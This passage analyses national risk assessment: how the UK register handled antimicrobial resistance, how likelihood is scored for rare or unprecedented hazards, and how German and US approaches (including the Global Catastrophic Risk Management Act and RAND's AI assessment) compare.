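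Antimicrobial resistance only partly joined the register in 2015, the year often given for its entry. The Cabinet Office described it and gave some casualty figures, but did not assign it a likelihood or a place on the matrix. Officials expected resistant infections to increase markedly over the next 20 years, four times the period the register covered.

### Ten million deaths a year

The best-known figure about resistance is a projection that it will kill 10 million people a year worldwide by 2050. It comes from a review that David Cameron, then prime minister, commissioned from the economist Jim O'Neill in 2014. O'Neill's first paper, published that December, put the toll at the time at about 700,000 deaths a year. The consultancy KPMG and the research institute RAND Europe modelled how that toll might grow. The 10 million figure is from a pessimistic scenario in which resistance rises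 sharply and the number of infections doubles.

In *PLOS Medicine* in 2016, De Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth criticised the projection. They accepted that resistance was a serious problem, but argued that estimates of the current toll were too unreliable to support a forecast so far ahead. Much of the world had little surveillance, so the modellers had to extend data from a few well-monitored countries to the rest.

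In 2022 Murray and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that bacterial resistance caused about 1.3 million deaths in 2019, which the UK government describes as double the toll of malaria. That estimate includes only deaths that would not have happened if the same bacteria had been treatable. Counting everyone whose death involved a resistant infection brings the total to almost 5 million. In 2024 the same research project forecast about 1.9 million deaths in 2050 on the narrow count and 8.2 million on the broad one. O'Neill's 10 million is about five times the narrow forecast and fairly close to the broad one, although his total also included diseases such as malaria and HIV that are not bacterial.

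British estimates have changed in a similar way. The government's figure for annual deaths in the UK rose from about 2,000 in 2020 to 7,600 in 2023. But severe resistant infections in England fell from just over 60,000 in 2018 to nearly 58,000 in 2022, so most of the increase in estimated deaths is probably due to a different way of counting.

These projections and estimates cannot explain why the government decided to list resistance. Davies made her request almost two years before O'Neill's first paper, and the modelling workshops took place before Cameron commissioned the review. That first paper appeared three months before the 2015 register, so it may have affected the wording or strengthened support for the entry. O'Neill's final report, the criticism in *PLOS Medicine* and the newer estimates all came later.

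The projection did shape how officials later described the hazard. The 2020 register included the projected 10 million deaths and a related estimate of $100 trillion in lost economic output by 2050. The government's 2025 chapter on resistance kept the economic estimate but omitted the projected deaths.

### On the matrix and off it again

In 2017 the Cabinet Office still had not placed antimicrobial resistance on either of its two matrices. In December 2020 officials formally assessed and plotted it for the first time, as number 27 of 38 risks. By then they had merged the National Risk Assessment into the National Security Risk Assessment, and the new register covered a broader range of risks.

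The matrix did not suit antimicrobial resistance well. Its horizontal axis showed the chance that the reasonable worst case would happen within the next year, but HM Government wrote that resistance "is not a future threat" and reported 165 severe resistant infections a day in England. In the same edition, officials left Covid-19 off the matrix because it was already happening, and by that reasoning they should have left resistance off too.

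Officials could have scored the harm that resistance does in an ordinary year. With about 2,000 deaths, it would reach the top band for fatalities, and its likelihood would be close to certain. That score would be accurate, but planners couldn't use it to judge how much worse things could get. Officials could instead have scored a sudden outbreak like the one described in 2015. That would be a distinct event, but it has no precedent, and its likelihood changes as resistance spreads. The public entry does not include the scenario that officials scored, so readers can see where number 27 is on the matrix without knowing which scenario it represents.

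The government removed chronic risks, including antimicrobial resistance, from the public register in August 2023, as Owen reported in *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (2023). Officials had first given resistance a public position on the matrix less than three years earlier, nearly eight years after Davies's report. The government then published no full assessment of resistance as a national risk until July 2025, when it included a chapter on resistance in its analysis of chronic risks.

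### What each kind of entry gives planners

The 2016 assessment of pandemic influenza, which the government has since released in part, shows what a full acute entry contained. The following table compares that assessment with the 2025 chapter on antimicrobial resistance.

| | Pandemic influenza, 2016 (acute) | Antimicrobial resistance, 2025 (chronic) |
|---|---|---|
| Future described | one worst case: up to half the population ill and 750,000 deaths | several possibilities, from slower growth in resistance to riskier routine operations |
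| Severity | scores for 17 kinds of harm, such as deaths, transport and schooling | current deaths, infections and costs, with no score |
| Likelihood | a place on a five-point scale | none |
| Confidence | "high", with a reason | no rating |
| Connected risks | four, including animal disease and telecommunications failure | seven, including heatwaves and organised crime |
| Use in planning | five national planning assumptions | examples of existing policies and a workshop exercise |

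An acute entry has the most practical effect through the planning assumptions. For each consequence that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties, officials base the national planning figure on the risk that would cause the most of it. In a hypothetical example from the Cabinet Office, a flood could injure 1,000 people and a terrorist attack 400, so planners prepare for 1,000. The government is also expected to write specific plans for the most serious risks.

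An acute entry for resistance might have changed less than this suggests. Planners already had to prepare for 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza, so an outbreak that killed 80,000 would not have raised the figure. The entry would have been useful for prompting specific plans. Hospitals, for example, would have had to work out how to isolate thousands of patients with an untreatable infection and which operations to stop.

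In the chronic analysis, the UK government suggests that organisations plan ahead by choosing several chronic risks and writing short scenarios in which they combine. They then work out the consequences over periods from one year to more than 20, and choose three measures to take. This suits a hazard that interacts with many others. In the chapter on resistance, for example, the government links heatwaves to resistance because people displaced by disasters may live in insanitary conditions that help it spread. But the exercise is voluntary, and the chapter sets no level of harm that a hospital or local forum must be ready for. The government also notes that the measures it lists may not be current policy.

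The best argument for putting resistance on the chronic list is that emergency services can do little about its causes. Over many years, doctors and farmers have to use fewer antimicrobials, and companies have to develop new ones. The government had a strategy for this before resistance appeared in the public register, so the work did not depend on an entry. UK farms have since cut their use of antimicrobials by 59% from the 2014 level.

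However, the move to the chronic list left no place for the sudden outbreak described in 2015. An untreatable blood infection that spread through hospitals within months would be an emergency, even though the resistance behind it had developed over decades. In the chronic analysis, officials do connect resistance to outbreaks of new diseases and pandemics. During Covid-19, for example, patients on ventilators relied on antibiotics to prevent and treat secondary infections. But officials do not estimate how many more people would die in a pandemic if those antibiotics failed. The government could keep the trend on the chronic list and add a resistant outbreak to the acute one, where departments would have to estimate such numbers.

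### How much Davies's position mattered

The Lords committee had warned about resistance in 1998, but its warning did not get resistance onto the register. Davies obtained a government commitment within six months of her report. The evidence had grown in the meantime, but her position also gave her advantages that the volcanologists who warned about Icelandic ash did not have. MPs invited her to give evidence, journalists reported what she said, and the government responded publicly to her recommendations.

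It probably mattered even more that Davies worked inside the department that would be responsible for the risk. For years, public bodies had referred the space scientists to one another because none accepted responsibility for solar storms. The Department of Health could add resistance to its own register and start preparing the case for the national one without waiting for another department. Davies also knew which document she wanted to change and which office controlled it, so officials had to give a definite answer.

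Some kind of entry might have followed without her, because the department was already preparing its strategy and international bodies were paying more attention to resistance. But no event like the ash cloud forced the government to act in 2013, and no other request from that time was as specific or as prominent.

Davies's influence had limits, however. The first public text on resistance appeared two years after her report. Volcanic ash took about as long after the eruption, but assessors had an ash scenario they could score. Davies had made the case for listing resistance, but officials still had to decide what event the entry should describe. She left the post in 2019, a year before resistance first appeared on the matrix.

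## Scoring likelihood when there is no frequency to count

Once officials choose the event an entry describes, the responsible department must put it in one of the register's five likelihood bands. The department can count past events for river floods, but it needs another method for a hazard with little or no record. The choice of method can move the hazard by several bands or keep it off the register.

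### From return periods to bands

Scientists usually describe a rare natural event by its return period, such as once a century. The register uses the chance of at least one event in five years. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of five years in a row without the event is (1 − p)^5, so the chance of at least one event is 1 − (1 − p)^5. This gives 4.9% for a once-a-century event and 2.5% for a once-in-200-years event.

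The 5–25% band covers return periods from about 98 years down to about 18, so the common once-a-century benchmark falls just outside it. The scenarios for severe space weather rest largely on this benchmark, and estimates of how often a Carrington-size storm occurs range from once in 80 years, which is inside the band, to once in 330, which is outside it. Severe space weather still has to go in a single column, and the UK government put it in the 5–25% band in the 2026 matrix.

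The likelihood score also depends on the length of the period. The 2020 register used the same percentage boundaries as today's but applied them to a single year, as the matrix reproduced in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* shows. A natural hazard with a yearly chance of 0.5% has therefore moved from the second band to the third. Most rare hazards would also move up one band, and a reader comparing the two editions could easily mistake this for growing danger.

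### What a clean record can rule out

The longer people have watched for an event without seeing it, the more confident they can be that it is unlikely. Suppose an event has not happened in n years. If its yearly chance were 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a record like that would occur only 5% of the time, so we can take this figure as the highest plausible yearly chance. It is about 3% after 100 years without the event and 53% after four, so we can learn almost nothing from a new technology's first four years without a disaster.

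The same formula gives the length of clean record that would justify each of the register's lower bands.

| To show that the five-year chance is below | Event-free years needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | about 50 |
| 5% | about 290 |
| 1% | about 1,500 |
| 0.2% | about 7,500 |

Few of the systems in the register are 290 years old, so a department that puts a failure of modern technology in one of the three lowest bands must have some reason other than the absence of past failures. The formula also assumes that the chance of failure stays the same every year. If that chance is rising, the absence of past failures is even weaker evidence that failure is unlikely.

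A handful of past events still leaves the likelihood uncertain. Officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year because there were three in the twentieth century. With three events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5% a year. Over five years that is 3% to 36%, which covers three of the five likelihood bands.

### Long records and models

The government's main study of these problems is the Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks*, published in January 2012. The Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence commissioned it, and Sir John Beddington convened the panel in autumn 2010, a few months after the ash cloud. The panel included the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the volcano specialist Willy Aspinall. The review advised departments to use probabilistic analysis where they could, which means estimating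 the chances of many different levels of damage instead of describing one worst case.

The review suggests using extreme value analysis where data exist, as scientists have done for solar storms. The panel's example was an unpublished study of where an airline's planes touch down at Heathrow. Most pilots land near the start of the runway, but the pattern of unusually long landings suggested that the record would be broken from time to time. Heathrow had more than 230,000 landings a year, and the panel imagined a jumbo jet one day overshooting the runway and ending up on the M25 motorway.

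This method can fail when extreme events come from a different process than ordinary ones, or when scientists misjudge the process. Before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, scientists had not thought that part of the fault could produce an earthquake that large.

When a disaster has never happened but its components have, analysts can model how the components would combine. The runway accident might need a long landing, a brake failure and a very wet runway. Suppose, for illustration, that these occur in one landing in 1,000, one in 100,000 and one in ten. If they are independent, all three coincide in one landing in a billion, or about once in 4,300 years at Heathrow. But rain might make both long landings and brake failures more likely. If it makes each five times as likely as on an average day, the accident happens about once in 170 years. Changing only the assumption about how the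 causes are connected moves the accident from the lowest band on the register's scale to the third.

Models are usually better at estimating harm than likelihood. An epidemiologist can work out how many people a virus with given properties would kill, but that doesn't help predict when such a virus will appear.

### Near misses and analogues

The panel recommended that government review near misses, in which a serious risk almost materialises. Near misses show that a hazard is physically possible and reveal weak points in existing plans. In 1982, a British Airways flight narrowly survived volcanic ash, but British assessors made no use of this near miss for almost 30 years.

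Near misses are harder to turn into a probability. A country might have two near misses a year for ten years and no disaster. By the formula for clean records, up to 14% of near misses could end in disaster, which allows a yearly chance of up to 26%. Ten years with no near misses and no disasters would give the same upper limit. Counting near misses therefore lowers the limit only if engineers can find out separately how often one turns into a disaster, perhaps from tests. The count also depends on people's willingness to report, so an industry that becomes more open about its mistakes will appear to be getting more dangerous.

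Another approach is to borrow the frequency of a similar hazard, or another country's experience. The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar enough. Sam Hilton, a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, interviewed a dozen current and former civil servants about the NSRA, mostly before Covid-19. Hilton told the Lords in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that officials based their pandemic estimates on fairly recent outbreaks, such as the 1918 influenza, SARS and Ebola, and left out the nineteenth-century cholera pandemics and the various epidemics of plague.

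The civil servants still thought the 2017 estimate of at most 100 deaths from a new disease had been justifiable on the evidence of the time. Yet in 2016 the World Economic Forum had warned that a disease like SARS could kill tens of millions. British officials based their estimate on the SARS outbreak as it had happened, while the Forum considered what a worse one would look like.

### Asking experts

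Where data are too sparse for any of this, the Government Office for Science suggests expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining estimates from specialists. In the best-known version, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft, the specialists first give a best guess and a range for test questions whose answers the organisers know. The organisers give more weight to specialists whose ranges were narrow but still contained the truth about as often as they should. The specialists then estimate the unknown quantity, and the organisers combine the estimates using these weights.

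Judging experts by their answers to test questions favours those who assess their own uncertainty well, which is a better criterion than seniority. But for an unprecedented hazard, the questions have to come from related subjects, and an expert who is well calibrated on past earthquakes may be poorly calibrated on an event that nobody has seen.

Choosing the panel is one of the main difficulties. Many scientists dread being wrong in public, so they refuse to commit until there is more evidence, or defer to a colleague. The review suggests picking people who don't have this fear as strongly, but acknowledges having no way to identify them. Choosing people who are willing to answer also carries a risk, because those most willing to estimate the likelihood of a strange new hazard may be those with the strongest opinions about it.

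Specialists can also disagree without anyone being careless. In 1993 an explosion at the Galeras volcano in Colombia killed several scientists and some accompanying tourists. Instruments had recorded a few rare seismic signals beforehand, but the other usual signs of an eruption were missing. Aspinall and colleagues later reconstructed the decision using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. They showed that two people could have reached different views of the danger by giving these signs different but equally plausible weights.

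A hazard's likelihood band can also depend on how organisers combine the experts' estimates. Suppose three experts put the five-year chance of a hazard at 0.1%, 0.5% and 10%. The average is 3.5%, which falls in the third band, but the median is 0.5%, which falls in the second. The highest estimate accounts for almost all of the average, but the median would be the same if that estimate were 1% or 50%. If a department publishes only the band, readers can't see how much the experts disagreed or how their estimates were combined.

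### Scoring vulnerability instead of probability

Several critics would rather assess vulnerability, meaning how badly a hazard would hurt the country given its present defences. *Written evidence submitted by Sam Hilton*, a parallel submission from February 2021, describes vulnerability assessment as a practice that private companies are increasingly adopting. It needs no time horizon, so it avoids the problem of different hazards needing different ones. In *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (2021), Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists what the assessors would examine, including existing protections, the government's ability to manage the crisis and how quickly the threat would develop.

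Assessors can measure some of this without knowing the cause of the emergency. Professor Jim Hall told the Lords committee that when researchers simulated failures in the electricity system, other infrastructure that depended on electricity also failed in 40% of cases. That result is the same whether a storm or a cyber attack causes the first failure.

A vulnerability score can't show whether a large asteroid deserves more money than floods, because every country is extremely vulnerable to a large asteroid. Someone still has to judge which hazards are plausible enough to consider. Governments can also misjudge their own defences. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the UK second in the world for health security, a few months before Covid-19 emerged. Departments that score their own preparedness may also be tempted to adjust the result. Hilton's interviewees already suspected departments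 of exaggerating or playing down risks to affect their priority.

Vulnerability is most useful as a second score alongside likelihood, because it would show planners where the country is exposed even if the likelihood is little more than a guess.

### How an extreme scenario drops out

A risk assessment can exclude an extreme scenario before anyone scores it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released part of an official description of the NSRA method from when the assessment looked two years ahead. To be included, an accident or natural hazard generally needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For deliberate attacks, officials could instead show that someone had the intent and capability and that the UK was vulnerable.

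Nobody could establish a probability as low as 1 in 100,000 from experience, because it would take about 300,000 event-free years, roughly as long as our species has existed. The document also converts this figure incorrectly to 0.00001%, which is one in ten million.

Hilton objects mainly that this threshold forces assessors to exclude hazards based on extremely speculative estimates. Hilton also objects that it doesn't account for the scale of the harm. Suppose an event with a yearly chance just below the threshold would kill five million people. Over the very long run, that averages almost 50 deaths a year. An accident that killed 1,100 people once a century would average 11 deaths a year, yet it would qualify easily and receive the top score for deaths.

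Hilton also points out that safety regulators ask nuclear power stations to keep the risk of death to any member of the public below 1 in 100,000 a year. This comparison is less convincing, because the nuclear figure is the risk to one person. If a disaster that would kill a tenth of the country's population had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, it would add only one in a million to each person's yearly risk of death.

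Hazards that pass the threshold can still end up in the lowest band, where officials have more freedom not to write specific plans. Ord roughly estimates a 1 in 30 chance over the next century that engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe, from which humanity would never recover. Spread evenly, that is 0.17% in five years, which belongs in the lowest band. Ord's figure for nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 over a century, falls on the old entry threshold. The highest figure for any single threat, 1 in 10 for unaligned artificial intelligence, comes to about 0.5% in five years, which belongs in the second band. These numbers are personal judgements and may be far too high, but even an official who accepted them would put none of these catastrophes above the second of the five bands.

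Scoring likelihood over a short horizon can miss hazards that are unlikely now but will be much more likely later. A hazard with a yearly chance of 0.01% for the next five years and 1% for the 15 years after that has a five-year chance of 0.05%, which is in the lowest band, but a 20-year chance of 14%. If defences take ten years to build, a department that waits for the score to rise will start too late.

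The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) criticised the NSRA's two-year horizon for this reason. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Hilton gives the example of disinformation, which had been a trend for some time but first appeared in the register in 2020, after false stories had led people to attack 5G phone masts.

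Officials also decide how severe a scenario to consider before they estimate its likelihood. In 2011 the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told MPs that the worst case for influenza was a bird flu that spread between people and killed 60% of those infected. Planners considered this "almost unpreparable for". They used the 1918 pandemic instead because the NHS could reasonably plan for it at a reasonable cost.

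Ferguson's account supports Robert Hall's claim about the influenza scenario, since it shows that affordability influenced the rates of illness and death used in it. If half of a population of 60 million had caught the virus in Ferguson's account, 18 million people would have died, which is 24 times the official worst case.

A hospital can sensibly leave such a scenario out of its plans because no hospital could cope with it, but there is more reason to include it in an assessment that ministers use to compare risks. Ministers might decide to spend more on bird flu surveillance precisely because the health service could not manage an outbreak that severe. The matrix does not show them the difference in scale, since 750,000 deaths and 18 million both belong in the top row.

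The 2020 entry on financial crises seems hard to reconcile with other government work, which had put the likelihood of a crisis at 4.5% and the cost at about £1.2 trillion. Hilton calculates that the register's worst case appears to be ten times less likely and 10,000 times less costly. One would expect a worst case to be less likely than an ordinary crisis, but to cost more.

### What the reviews changed

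The Lords committee, which had read a version of the NSRA, reported in December 2021 that estimates of likelihood were often uncertain by a factor of ten or more, enough to cover two or three of the register's bands. It also found that the matrix could give "a false sense of confidence". The Royal Academy of Engineering, which began its review in January 2021 at the Cabinet Office's request, advised officials to base decisions on impact and preparedness, because they cannot assess likelihood with the same confidence for every risk.

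The government replied to the Lords in March 2022, in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). The table compares the main proposals on scoring with what followed.

| Proposal | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More scrutiny by outside experts | Government Office for Science, Royal Academy of Engineering | Adopted, with expert panels that review the assessments |
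| A five-year horizon | House of Lords | Adopted, except for malicious risks, which stay at two years |
| A 15-year assessment for low-likelihood and chronic risks, among others | House of Lords | The 2022 reply offered no more than five years |
| Updates when a risk changes | House of Lords, Royal Academy of Engineering | Adopted as a rolling process |
| A separate process for chronic risks | Royal Academy of Engineering | Adopted |
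| Several scenarios for one risk | House of Lords, Royal Academy of Engineering | Partly adopted, where the effects and the response would differ |
| Less weight on likelihood | Royal Academy of Engineering | Likelihood is still one axis of the 2026 matrix |
| A score for vulnerability or preparedness | House of Lords, Royal Academy of Engineering | Not in the published matrix; officials are piloting the academy's version |

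The academy says that officials implemented many of its recommendations in the 2021/22 assessment, and the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* (2023) credits the review with influencing the 2023 register. Most of the adopted changes concern who takes part, how often officials update the assessment and how far ahead they look. The longer horizon improves the assessment of hazards that may grow within a few years. But a department must still choose a likelihood band for a hazard that has never occurred, and the published method does not specify how.

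### The case for a threshold

There is a good case for excluding very unlikely hazards. The 2019 NSRA already contained more than 130 risks. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, looked at the 38 in the 2020 public register and doubted that they were much of a guide to priorities. The 2026 register has 95. An entry on exploding stars is no use to someone in a local resilience forum who has only a few hours for planning. The Lords committee asked officials to pay more attention to low-likelihood risks, but it also complained that the NSRA was too long.

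The country still has some defence against a hazard left off the list. The Cabinet Office points out that plans for common consequences give some protection against emergencies that nobody foresaw. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, also defended the short horizon, telling the Lords that forecasts become less certain over longer periods. This is true, but the horizon should also depend on how long it takes to prepare.

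The other argument is that an invented number is worse than none. Once a guess of 0.5% appears on a matrix, readers will compare it with figures based on decades of flood data. For this reason, the public matrix at the time of the Blackett review had no numbers on its axes. Hilton agrees that uncertain estimates can give a false impression of precision. But an official who excludes a hazard for being less likely than 1 in 100,000 has also relied on an estimate, and if that estimate is a guess, excluding the hazard is no better justified than listing it.

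A threshold therefore works well for hazards such as asteroids, where astronomers have a physical basis for their estimates, but badly where the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Officials partly recognised this difference in their method. They put rejected proposals on a list of "risks under review", and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's document gives several possible reasons, including a likelihood below the threshold and "not enough evidence to be able to assess it".

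Those two reasons call for different responses. If good evidence shows that a hazard is extremely unlikely, officials can safely leave it on the review list until something changes. But leaving it there will not produce evidence they lack, and the Government Office for Science advised departments without enough evidence to assess a hazard to commission the missing research themselves.

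## Checking the choice against other countries' assessments

Other governments have assessed some of the same hazards as the UK, with equally thin evidence but under different rules. Germany published a scenario for a coronavirus pandemic almost seven years before Covid-19, and the United States passed a law that requires officials to list even very unlikely catastrophes.

Most of these national assessments are fairly recent. The Netherlands and the UK led from 2007, according to *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?* (2013), and by 2013 Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and a growing number of European countries were producing them too.

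### Space weather outside the UK

Mike Hapgood (2015), who coordinated the British scenarios, wrote that the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States also considered severe space weather a major national risk. Sweden's own experience could explain its view, since the solar storms of 2003 cut off power to some customers there for an hour. That explanation is less convincing for the Netherlands, because the usual examples of storm damage come from Quebec and Sweden.

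Hapgood instead credits studies of how vulnerable modern technology is, especially the Royal Academy of Engineering's. That can only be part of the explanation, because the academy published its study in 2013, a year after the UK listed the hazard. Hapgood was also close to the British work and may have overestimated its influence abroad. Still, three countries with such different experience of solar storms reached the same view, which suggests that shared research mattered more than damage at home.

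The American case supports the same conclusion. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure, has a list of emerging risks that includes space weather and AI. According to the OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, CISA drew on research from many sources, including NATO, the World Economic Forum and the OECD.

Congress has also legislated on solar storms. The U.S. Code provides for risk assessments every four years of geomagnetic disturbances, which solar storms cause, and electromagnetic pulses, the bursts of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. It also requires a report on protective technology by December 2020 and every four years after that until 2032. Both hazards threaten the electricity grid, so preparing for solar storms may have gained political support from people mainly worried about nuclear weapons.

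### Germany's modified SARS virus

German law requires the federal government to analyse national risks together with the states, and the interior ministry reports the results to parliament every year. A steering committee of ministries chooses the hazards. A working group of federal agencies then writes the scenarios, and the agency with the relevant expertise leads each one. Like the British, the agencies look for a reasonable worst case. But in 2012 they analysed only two hazards, a pandemic and a flood from melting snow. The federal government's *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2012* (2013) describes both scenarios in detail.

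No emergency in Germany prompted the pandemic scenario. In 2020, when Left party MPs asked why officials had chosen a coronavirus, the federal government replied that the working group had proposed it after a survey of ministries and agencies about which hazards to consider. The 2012 report mentions a new coronavirus, later named MERS, that was known to have infected six people. But officials thought it spread poorly between people, if at all, and based the scenario on SARS, which had quickly overstretched very different health systems in 2003.

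The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, led the work. It invented a virus called "Modi-SARS", which people can pass on from their first symptoms. SARS patients were infectious only once they were clearly ill, so isolating them was more effective.

In the scenario, the virus passes from wild animals to people at markets in Southeast Asia, and ten infected travellers bring it to Germany. Each patient infects three others on average, and 10% of patients die. There is no drug against the virus, and no vaccine for the first three years. Survivors are immune for 360 days, after which a mutated form can infect them again.

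From day 48 to day 408, the authorities quarantine contacts, close schools and cancel large events. This reduces the average number of people each patient infects from 3 to 1.6. An epidemic grows as long as that number is above 1, so the measures slow the virus without stopping it. The institute also modelled what would happen with no measures.

| Wave | Total who fall ill, with measures | Ill at the peak, with measures | Ill at the peak, without measures |
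|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 million | 6 million | 19 million |
| 2 | 23 million | 3 million | 6.5 million |
| 3 | 26 million | 2.3 million | 3.3 million |

That makes 78 million cases in a population of 80 million, though some people fall ill more than once. At least 7.5 million die. The measures also delay the first peak from about day 170 to day 300, which gives authorities time to produce and distribute protective equipment. British planners had no comparable estimate of what countermeasures could achieve.

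German officials put the pandemic in class C, for events expected once in 100 to 1,000 years. Over five years, that is a 0.5% to 4.9% chance. In 2012 British officials gave almost the same range, 0.5% to 5%, for an outbreak of a new infectious disease, but their scenario had 251 cases, while the German one had 7.5 million deaths.

The British and the Germans both used the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto as evidence. The British took it as their worst case, while the Germans cited it to show how few cases can start a global epidemic, since one hotel guest had set off 225 infections there. Both readings were reasonable, but the Germans also considered what would have happened if the virus had been slightly harder to contain.

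The German scenario still missed an important feature of Covid-19, its spread by people who don't know they are ill. In the model, patients become infectious only about two and a half hours before their symptoms begin, so such spread is rare.

### What Germany did with the scenario

Under the German method, officials describe what could happen, and politicians are then supposed to decide which risks are acceptable and what to do about the others. There is little sign that they did so for Modi-SARS. The interior committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, put the report on its agenda three times in 2013 and dealt with it once, on 17 June.

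Germany's 16 states are responsible for preparing for disasters and pandemics. In July 2020 the federal government told MPs that it knew of no steps the states had taken because of the analysis. The clearest use it could name was a 2017 law on food supply in a crisis, which drew partly on the scenario. It also pointed to federal ministries' work on the national pandemic plan in 2017, but that plan focused on new influenza viruses. So Germany's main pandemic plan, like the UK's, was still for influenza, even though Germany had a detailed coronavirus scenario.

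The scenario had also predicted shortages of protective equipment and disinfectant. The MPs quoted the head of a trade association, who said the analysis had never reached disinfectant manufacturers. The government replied that the analysis had been public and available to every business. This was true, but few manufacturers are likely to read parliamentary papers to forecast demand.

The government also argued that Modi-SARS differed substantially from the virus behind Covid-19. Modi-SARS was far deadlier, but a milder virus can cause the same shortages if enough people need protection at once. Officials returned to pandemics before Covid-19, in the federal risk analysis of 2017. Sommer (2020) discusses its recommendations on pandemics and how it reached the interior committee.

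### A law that requires a list

The United States took a different approach in December 2022, when Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its annual defence legislation. The Act, in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*), covers events that could seriously harm human civilisation worldwide, including those that could cause human extinction. It makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) jointly responsible for reporting on these events to four congressional committees.

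The report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately. It must also analyse the most worrying threats one by one, but the Secretary has to estimate their likelihood only where "reasonably feasible and credible". The Secretary must at least list every threat that could be catastrophic, including very unlikely ones. The report must also explain the assessment's limitations and how further research could help.

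These rules avoid two problems in the British method. American officials cannot leave a hazard off the list for being too unlikely, and they can keep one on it while its likelihood is unknown. The duty to explain the limits resembles the Government Office for Science's advice to commission missing research, but the American duty is law.

The Act's examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". These do not name AI, though the Act is sometimes described as doing so. The AEI's *Global existential risks*, a commentary from an American think tank, puts AI first among six areas that Congress wanted assessed. AI does appear by name in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254*, in which the committee explained the bill, but the committee's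 concern there was that people might abuse AI.

The law's wording is broader than the committee's example. Because it includes accidental threats from developing a technology, it can cover AI systems that escape human control as well as people who misuse them. With this wording, Congress could include AI without first deciding which scenario was most plausible.

As introduced in the U.S. Congress in June 2022, the bill would have required the President to set up an interagency committee within 90 days. In the final law, Congress instead gave the task to one department and told it to coordinate with the others. This makes it clearer who is responsible if the work is late or poor.

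### AI in the RAND assessment

The Department of Homeland Security then sponsored a study by RAND, a research organisation, to inform FEMA's response to the Act. RAND (2024) assessed the five specific hazards in the law and chose AI as the sixth. The law's phrase "emerging technologies" could have covered many other technologies, such as engineered pathogens, which came under pandemics instead.

For each hazard, RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* describes the causes, the main uncertainties and whether the risk is likely to change in the next decade. It estimates likelihood and consequences where feasible, but the researchers chose not to focus on probabilities. This let them assess AI alongside asteroids despite very different evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, and geologists can date old eruptions, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count.

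Such an assessment does little to help ministers or members of Congress divide money between AI and supervolcanoes, but it can show them which risks are growing. When a technology is developing quickly, experts may agree on whether its risk is growing long before they agree on how large it is.

The timetable is much less suitable for AI. Congress wanted the first report by December 2023 and further ones every ten years, so the next is not due until 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes, but an assessment of AI from 2024 is already out of date. The UK's rolling updates would suit AI better, but the UK register has no entry for AI loss of control.

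The Act also requires a new annex to federal emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe, including one that disables several kinds of infrastructure for a long time. Such a plan could help after many kinds of disaster, but it would not help anyone regain control of an AI system.

Outside the Act, American officials have no single process for identifying new risks. One official told the OECD that senior leaders usually raise them after intelligence briefings or other warnings. A pilot project with RAND took three to four years to produce ten papers on emerging risks. The OECD considers that pace too slow for a horizon of five to ten years. The official also described "significant challenges" with risks that have no precedent or fall outside anyone's existing powers.

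A government can have AI on several lists and still lack a scenario for loss of control. In 2023 the White House issued an executive order that told departments to act on AI, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Department of Homeland Security's research arm had also put several AI topics on its list of emerging technologies, including hostile uses of AI, fake content and swarms of autonomous machines. None of these is specifically about losing control of an advanced AI system.

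### What the international comparisons cover

The OECD has compared these systems more widely in *National Risk Assessments* (2018), which covers 20 member countries, and in *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks*, which draws on a survey of 34 countries for 2017 to 2023. Pursiainen and Rød (2020) explain in *National disaster risk assessments in Europe* that EU members must also prepare national assessments, under a process that began in the late 2000s and was meant to make the assessments more alike.

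However, countries can share the same framework and still disagree about which hazards to include in their risk registers. The OECD recommends that governments define critical risks by both their likelihood and their potential for nationally significant consequences. That leaves each government to decide how far ahead to look and what to do when the likelihood is unknown. The British, German and American rules differ on both points.

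| | UK register | German analysis of 2012 | US Act of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to include | Cabinet Office | Committee of ministries | Congress gives examples; the Secretary completes the list |
| Hazards covered | 95 in 2026 | Two that year | All potential global catastrophes |
| Likelihood | Chance within five years, or two for attacks | Average interval between events | Estimates for the next 30 years, where feasible for single threats |
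| Very unlikely hazards | Generally excluded below a threshold | Eligible if plausible and of national importance | Must be on the list |
| Publication | Public version of a classified assessment | Detailed scenarios in a parliamentary paper | Report to Congress; RAND's study is public |
| Updates | Rolling | New analyses each year | Every ten years |

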